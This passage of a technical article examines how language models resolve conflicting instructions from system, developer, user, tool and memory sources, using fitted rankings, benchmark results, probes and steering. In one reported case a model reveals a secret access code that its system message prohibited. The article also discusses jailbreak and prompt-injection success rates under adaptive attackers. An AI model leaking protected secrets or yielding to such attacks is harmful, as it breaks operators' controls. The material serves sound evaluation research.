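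In simulations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a fitted model a simulated person's ranking of four items and used it to predict that person's choice between two others. When the items had equal means but strong correlations, the median accuracy was 50% for a normal model fitted to pairs and 79% for one fitted to best-of-three choices. The gain was much smaller on real ratings of jokes, films and sushi, where the best-of-three model was at most slightly better than a model with no correlations, because some items were more popular than others. Correlations may matter little for instruction conflicts too, but pair data can't show whether they do.

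### Luce's choice axiom

An analyst with only pair data can still forecast larger conflicts by adding an assumption. The usual one is *Luce's choice axiom*. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the relative likelihood of choosing one item over another doesn't depend on what else is available. If the system beats the user at odds of 3.3 to 1 when only those two conflict, it must win 3.3 times as often as the user when a developer and a tool join in. The probability that source $i$ wins a conflict among the sources in a set $M$ is then

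$$P(i \text{ wins in } M)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in M}e^{u_j}}.$$

With two sources, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With four, it gives the first row of the four-way table above. The axiom also gives a probability for each complete order. In the resulting *Plackett-Luce model*, the top source is chosen by this formula, then the second from those that remain, and so on. For four sources, three strengths therefore determine all 23 free shares.

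Economists have long known a case in which the axiom fails, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace to Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. The usual version involves buses. If half of travellers prefer a red bus to a blue one, and travellers are evenly split between two companies' red buses, the axiom implies that two thirds will take a red bus when all three are available. But a second red bus gives travellers who prefer blue no reason to switch, so half should still take the blue bus.

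Near-duplicate instructions could produce the same failure. Suppose the user asks for field names such as `account-id`, a tool result specifies `accountId`, and a saved memory note specifies `_accountId`, so no reply can satisfy any two of them. If the model splits evenly in each two-way conflict, all three strengths are equal, and the axiom implies that each source will win a third of the three-way conflicts. But if the model first chooses between hyphens and capital letters, the user will win half the time, and the tool and memory will win a quarter each. Adding the memory note would then change the odds of the user's instruction against the tool's from even to 2:1.

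The axiom also fails for both mixtures at the start of this section. A Bradley-Terry fit to their shared pair rates predicts that A, B and C will win 45%, 34% and 21% of three-way conflicts. C actually wins 35% under both mixtures, because it is often at the top of an order and otherwise at the bottom. The fit gives C a single low strength, which cannot represent this split.

A good fit to the pairs doesn't show that the axiom holds. The invented table passes every test of Bradley-Terry described earlier, but it is equally compatible with the mixture in which the developer wins more four-way conflicts than any other source. Predicting larger conflicts from pair strengths therefore relies on an assumption that only larger conflicts can test.

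### Testing forecasts from pairs in WhoWins

Laddha and colleagues ran that test by fitting several models to the pairs alone and comparing the models' forecasts with the outcomes of larger conflicts. These larger conflicts cover all ten sets of three sources, with 96 trials each, and the full set of five, with 960 trials.

They measured each forecast by its *log score*, the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast that always gave the outcome a probability of 40% would score ln 0.4, or −0.92. Scores nearer zero are better, and the unit is the *nat*. A difference of 0.1 nats means one forecast gave the outcomes about 10% more probability than the other, on a geometric average.

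The score also measures what pair data leave out. In one example, A and B split evenly and each beats C 70% of the time. One model that fits these results has A, B and C winning 50%, 20% and 30% of three-way conflicts, while another has them winning 20%, 50% and 30%. A forecaster who has seen only pairs can't know which model is true. The safest forecast is 35%, 35% and 30%, which scores 0.066 nats per reply below the true probabilities under either model. Any other forecast does worse under at least one of them. The forecast from Luce's axiom scores 0.112 nats per reply below the true probabilities under both.

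For the real models, they compared these forecasts:

- *Uniform* gives every conflicting instruction the same chance.
- *Position* uses only the instruction's place among the conflicting lines.
- *Position and task line* also uses whether the instruction comes before or after the message that sets the task.
- *Strengths* uses one number per source and Luce's axiom, and ignores position.
- *Position and strengths* combines one number per source with the instruction's place.

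Each forecast includes an outcome for replies that no source won. The reference for comparison is the set of frequencies observed for each group of sources in each order. No forecast based only on the sources and their order can score higher on these data. The reference has an advantage because it is scored on the same replies that supplied its frequencies.

The table shows two models for which the forecasts ranked differently.

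| Forecast | Qwen3-14B without reasoning | Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.606 | −1.595 |
| Position | −1.176 | −1.537 |
| Position and task line | −1.078 | −1.519 |
| Strengths | −1.363 | −1.406 |
| Position and strengths | −1.193 | −1.398 |
| Reference | −0.910 | −1.182 |

For Qwen3-14B, position alone covers 62% of the distance from the uniform forecast to the reference, and strengths alone cover about 35%. Position alone also predicts the winner correctly in 69.7% of replies, the same share as the reference. The same model followed the later line in 89% of the two-way conflicts among user, tool and memory. For Qwen3.5-27B, position covers only 14% of the distance and strengths cover about 46%.

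Adding strengths to position slightly worsened the forecast for Qwen3-14B, by 0.017 nats (95% interval 0.009 to 0.026). Extra terms can't worsen a maximum-likelihood fit to the pairs, so whatever the strengths captured there didn't carry over to larger conflicts, possibly because the two-option restricted-action tasks appear only in the pairs.

Adding the task line's location to the position forecast improved it in all 26 combinations of model and setting, by 0.012 to 0.113 nats per reply. Laddha and colleagues first noticed this pattern in the Qwen 3 models and then applied the same term unchanged to the other two families, which makes the pattern more convincing than if they had found and tested it on the same models. Adding strengths to the position forecast helped in 15 combinations: 10 of 14 for Qwen 3.5, both gpt-oss models, and 3 of 10 for Qwen 3. The counts were the same when the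 forecast already included the task line's location.

The largest gain from strengths was 0.139 nats, for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning. Fitting the model to half of the scenarios and forecasting the other half gave nearly the same gain, 0.142 or 0.136 nats depending on which half was used for fitting. The reported intervals for these gains are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the fitted strengths.

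Even this gain doesn't show that the strengths measure the effect of source. The system-message lines come first in both the pairs and the larger sets, so their strengths can include the effect of position and still forecast well. They might forecast badly if the same instructions came later.

For some language models, no forecast from the pairs predicted larger conflicts well. With gpt-oss-20b, the combined forecast closes only about 12% of the gap between a uniform forecast and the reference. One possible explanation is that the odds between two sources change when a third is added, as they do with correlated pulls or near-duplicates. The effect of position may also take a different form in a longer prompt, or more replies may end without a winner. Fitting the same latent-strength models directly to the three-way results would help separate these explanations, because a model that still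 fits badly there has the wrong form, however well it fits the pairs.

### When several sources agree

In the trials described so far, each source asks for something different. Laddha and colleagues also ran conflicts in which three to five sources split into two groups. For example, the user and tool asked for one file location and the operator for another. They predicted how often the larger group would win by adding each member's probability of winning under the combined position-and-strengths model.

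Members of a camp make the same request, so this is the extreme case of near-duplicates. If a model treated repeated requests as one, a camp of two would win no more often than either member alone, or about half the time when the sources are evenly matched. If the model gave extra weight to agreement, the camp's chance of winning would exceed the sum of its members' chances.

The larger camp won 65.8% to 75.4% of decided replies, compared with predictions between 68.0% and 69.0%. Its share was significantly above the prediction in 13 of the 26 combinations and significantly below it in 2. The largest excess was 6.85 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B without reasoning. For the two gpt-oss models, the prediction was within about one percentage point of the observed share. Adding up the members' chances is therefore a reasonable approximation, though in some models agreement raises a camp's chance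 of winning slightly above that sum.

However, these results provide little support for the particular strengths. Laddha and colleagues point out that the prediction hardly varies between models, because the groupings spread the sources so widely that their strengths mostly average out. Dividing the number of sources in the larger camp by the total and averaging over the groupings gives about 69%, so a model with all its strengths set to zero would have done about as well.

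Agreement also didn't make a clear result more likely. In most combinations, the larger camp won a smaller share of all usable replies than predicted from the pairs, because more replies than predicted had no winner. The shortfall was 12.5 points for gpt-oss-20b.

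## What a fitted ranking shows about a model and its training

An analyst can use a fitted ranking to support claims about anything from one test to what a language model learned in training. Each claim in the table needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system won 77% of decided replies against the user in this test | The scoring identified the right winner | Scored replies and a count of undecided ones |
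| The sources have an order under this layout | One order fits every pair, beyond the scenarios in the test | All pairs, a transitivity test, and intervals that allow for repeated scenarios |
| The source itself gives an instruction its advantage | Position, wording and content don't explain the advantage | Both orders, swapped requests, and the same text in different roles |
| The strengths predict new conflicts | New conflicts resemble the old ones, and strengths combine as the model assumes | Forecasts scored on conflicts left out of the fit |
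| The model learned this order as a rule in training | No other habit produces the same replies, and training instilled the rule | A comparison before and after known training, and tests in which the rule and rival habits disagree |

A forecast can succeed without a source effect, as the position-only forecast for Qwen3-14B did.

Further behavioural tests can support or refute the first four claims, because they concern what a model does, but behaviour alone can't establish the last, which concerns why the model does it. Different procedures can produce the same replies in every conflict an analyst has tried. For example, the habit of following earlier lines could produce the results in the invented table. Even if the model does apply a rule about sources, an analyst can't tell from its replies whether the rule came from deliberate training on conflicts or from ordinary chat examples.

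The problem remains even when we know how a model was trained. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Jiang and others, who found that models fine-tuned to separate roles can rely on the type of task and on how close a line is to the start of the input.

### Noticing, resolving and carrying out

A win rate also combines several abilities. To follow the system over the user, a model has to detect the system's instruction, give it priority, and write a reply that obeys it. Suppose the user wins whenever any of these steps fails. The system's 77% in the invented table could then come from a model that misses the system's instruction in 23% of trials and makes no other errors, one that only ranks the two wrongly, also in 23% of trials, or one that succeeds at each step about 92% of the time. Bradley-Terry puts the system 1.2 above the user in all three cases, but training on priority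 would not help the first model.

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) call the three steps identification, resolution and realization, and assign each failure to the first step that went wrong. They took conflicts between system and user instructions from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. IHEval's checker graded each reply. For each failure, a language model read the written reasoning and judged whether it mentioned both instructions, recognised the conflict and gave priority to the right one.

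Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested on 541 conflicts about output rules and 1,860 about safety at each conversation length. On output rules, Qwen3.6's failures were mostly in resolution when nothing separated the instructions, but increasingly in identification as the conversation grew. On safety, its failures were mainly in resolution, while Claude's were mainly in realization. In one realization failure, the system message prohibited revealing a secret access code in the reply, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted the prohibition in its reasoning but included the access code in the pseudocode.

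A win rate can change a lot even when the model and the sources stay the same. In another test, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. Gemma stayed in English in 61.7% of replies after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. When a separate prompt asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, Gemma detected the conflict almost every time, regardless of the number of inserted exchanges. A low win rate therefore doesn't show that a model can't recognise the conflict.

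A model's ability to recognise the priority order does not show that it learned the order in training. Kariyappa and Suh had models review and revise their own drafts, which cut failures on output rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. But the review prompt included the priority order, so this shows only that the models can apply an order given in the prompt.

The split of failures between the steps is less certain than the pass rates. Kariyappa and Suh treat written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence of how the model reached its answer. Their definitions also count a missed conflict as a resolution failure, while their scoring procedure counts it as an identification failure, which could make identification failures look more common than they are. The solo control described earlier doesn't rely on written reasoning, but it can't distinguish a model's failure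 to notice an instruction from a failure to carry it out.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the outcome from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system in only 10% of conflicts. The best probe predicted the winning side with 97% balanced accuracy from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. The classifier given only the constraints, their assignment and their phrasing reached 80%, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%.

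Which instruction this model follows is largely determined before the first word of its reply. Random word choice probably explains little of the variation in outcomes, so most of what Thurstone's model would treat as fluctuations in instruction strength must come from differences between prompts. The win rates could not show this. The result also means that a model can almost always follow the user and still contain a readable signal of when it won't.

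The signal need not be a ranking of sources, though. Balp-Straffon and colleagues expected to find a signal because a model that produces both outcomes must represent the difference somewhere. They also probed Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, with peak accuracies of 95% and 93%. But Qwen's peak came at the last token of the reply, after it had written its answer, while gpt-oss-20b's came at the first. In these two models, probes trained on one category of constraint averaged only 50% and 56% on other categories, compared with 68% and 65% on their own. A general signal that the system will win should have transferred better to other categories.

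To test whether the signal affects the reply, Balp-Straffon and colleagues *steered* Llama-3.1-8B by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it generated replies. They used four conflicts, each with the two constraints assigned both ways, and discarded broken replies such as repetition loops. The most effective direction, the average of four probes each trained on one conflict, raised the share of replies that followed the system's constraint from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 0.156, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction controls the reply.

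Even the successful direction may not represent the system's authority. When the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, steering produced the system's format in 85% of valid replies. With the requests swapped, the rate stayed near zero. The conflict over verb tense showed the same pattern, with a rate of 95% for one assignment of the requests and almost zero for the other. In these two conflicts, the direction might favour one kind of output, whoever asks for it. In the other two, steering worked under both assignments, which better fits an effect of who makes the request. No one has repeated the experiment on another model or on the other 37 conflicts in the benchmark.

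Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, probed the same Llama model with a larger set of prompts based on *Control Illusion*. Some prompts put the two constraints in the system and user messages. Others put both in the user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. Probes predicted which constraint would win with an AUC above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their accuracy levelled off around layer 10 of 32. The direction that indicated a win for the system message had almost nothing in common with the direction for a CEO win. If that holds more widely, a single scale of authority for both message roles and job titles would describe this model poorly.

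Zeng also estimated how strongly each constraint pushed the model towards its first output token. The system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, while a constraint attributed to a majority of professionals contributed at least as much as a minority's in 71.0%. But the system and user constraints pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of prompts, compared with 16.4% for the majority and minority constraints. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting the conflict but failing to resolve it in the system's favour. The measure is rough, since a reply's first token reveals little about whether the reply will obey a length limit.

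Zeng's attempt to steer the model towards the system's instructions did not work as intended. On a question with conflicting word limits, stronger steering shortened the reply whether the system or the user had asked for brevity, and steering along a random direction sometimes had a similar effect. Zeng concludes that the original steering direction strengthens instruction following regardless of role, but it may only shorten replies.

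Evidence from a model's internals can therefore show when the outcome becomes predictable and whether changing a signal changes the reply. These experiments did not measure a latent strength for each source, and they cannot show which training produced the signal.

### A model with a published order

A ranking fitted to the gpt-oss models can be compared with the order OpenAI intended, because OpenAI has published that order. According to Laddha and colleagues, OpenAI trained the models to rank system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. OpenAI's guide to the models' message format places tools below users. WhoWins puts the operator's line in the developer message, so it doesn't test whether system messages outrank developer messages.

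| Test in WhoWins | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Agrees with the published order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer message beats a later user, tool or memory line, decided replies | 62.9% | 75.7% | Yes |
| User beats tool, decided replies | 77.2% | 68.6% | Yes |
| Reply follows the developer message, all usable replies | 34.6% | 51.0% | Not reliably |
| Change when the operator's text moves from a user message to the developer message (sent first; tool and file tasks) | −11.0 points | −14.2 points | No |

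An analyst would recover the intended order of developer, user and tool from the decided replies alone, but the fitted strengths are far from the absolute priority in the policy. The last row contradicts the policy more directly, since the developer role should help an instruction, although the tool definitions beside it may be part of the cause.

Agreement on ranking the user above the tool is weak evidence about hierarchy training, because the user came out ahead in all 26 combinations of model and setting, including every Qwen one, and part of the lead exists even without a conflict. The developer's majority in gpt-oss is more distinctive, because no Qwen combination gave an operator's first line a majority. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is close to gpt-oss-120b in total size and ran on the same serving software, but it followed that line in little more than a third of decided replies. The difference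 fits OpenAI's account of its training, but the two families also differ in their chat format and the rest of their training, and there are only two gpt-oss models.

The same inference can be badly wrong for a model whose training order is unknown. In the main WhoWins experiment, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the operator's line in only 6.1% of decided replies. Trials in both orders showed that much of this disadvantage comes from the line's early position, so the low rate needn't mean that the developer trained the model to put operators last, or trained it about operators at all. The analyst should report the observed order and leave the intended order open.

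Comparing one model before and after a known change in training gives much better evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5-Mini extra training on instruction conflicts and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R.

| OpenAI's internal evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |

The extra training didn't change the rate for system against developer, though someone who saw only the last column might credit it with all three results. The evaluations also can't show which step improved. OpenAI warns that a model that understands the priority order may still fail a conflict because the instructions are too complicated, so the company kept its training tasks simple.

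*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* describes a similar experiment in several model families. Training models to reason about conflicts between system and user instructions raised their scores on such conflicts by about 20 percentage points. It also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the training data did not cover, by up to 20 points. Improvement on unfamiliar conflicts makes it less likely that the models learned only a narrow habit, but it doesn't prove that they learned a general rule.

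### When a forecast is enough

A company that runs an application could reasonably object that it doesn't need to know why a model follows one instruction over another. It wants to know how often its policy will hold, and it can learn that from a forecast that works on new conversations, whether the model follows a rule, a habit or a preference for early lines. The company controls its own prompt layout, so it can test the model in that layout and count every failure. Insisting on a causal explanation first would delay useful safeguards.

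The argument depends on testing the forecast, and existing forecasts leave much unexplained. For gpt-oss-120b, a forecast using position and strengths fitted to pairs closed about 43% of the gap between a uniform guess and the observed frequencies in larger conflicts. Even picking the most frequent winner from those observed frequencies was right in only 46% of cases. A forecast can still estimate the overall failure rate well when it can't predict individual replies.

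The cause of a model's instruction priority matters more when conditions change. A new chat template can move the system message, a longer conversation can leave it far behind the latest request, and an attacker will look for arrangements the tests left out. Kariyappa and Suh found that their best safeguard for GPT-5.3 reduced failures by 86% on fixed prompts, but reduced successful attacks by only 45% when an attacker could revise each prompt up to eight times. The two tests used different tasks, so the attacker's revisions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that expects attacks should either test against attackers who adapt or find out what its model's priority depends on.

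Readers can judge a fitted ranking only if researchers report how they obtained it. The list below includes the *link*, the curve that converts differences in strength into win rates. The last column applies the list to the invented table. Because some entries are missing, the table supports only an order, and the layout that produced that order is unknown.

| Item | What to report | The invented table |
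|---|---|---|
| Layout | The message and position of each source's line, the place of the task, and the wording | Missing, so position could explain the order |
| Pairs | The pairs tested, with the number of scenarios and replies for each | All six pairs, 200 decided replies each; number of scenarios missing |
| Undecided replies | The number for each pair, and each source's wins as a share of all usable replies | Missing |
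| Link | The curve, any penalty or prior, and whether another curve changes the conclusions | Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood; Case V differs by less than one percentage point |
| Fit test | The statistic, its degrees of freedom, and the allowance for repeated scenarios | Chi-square below 0.1 on 3 degrees of freedom, assuming independent replies |
| Held-out forecast | The score on conflicts left out of the fit, beside a uniform guess and a position-only forecast | None |
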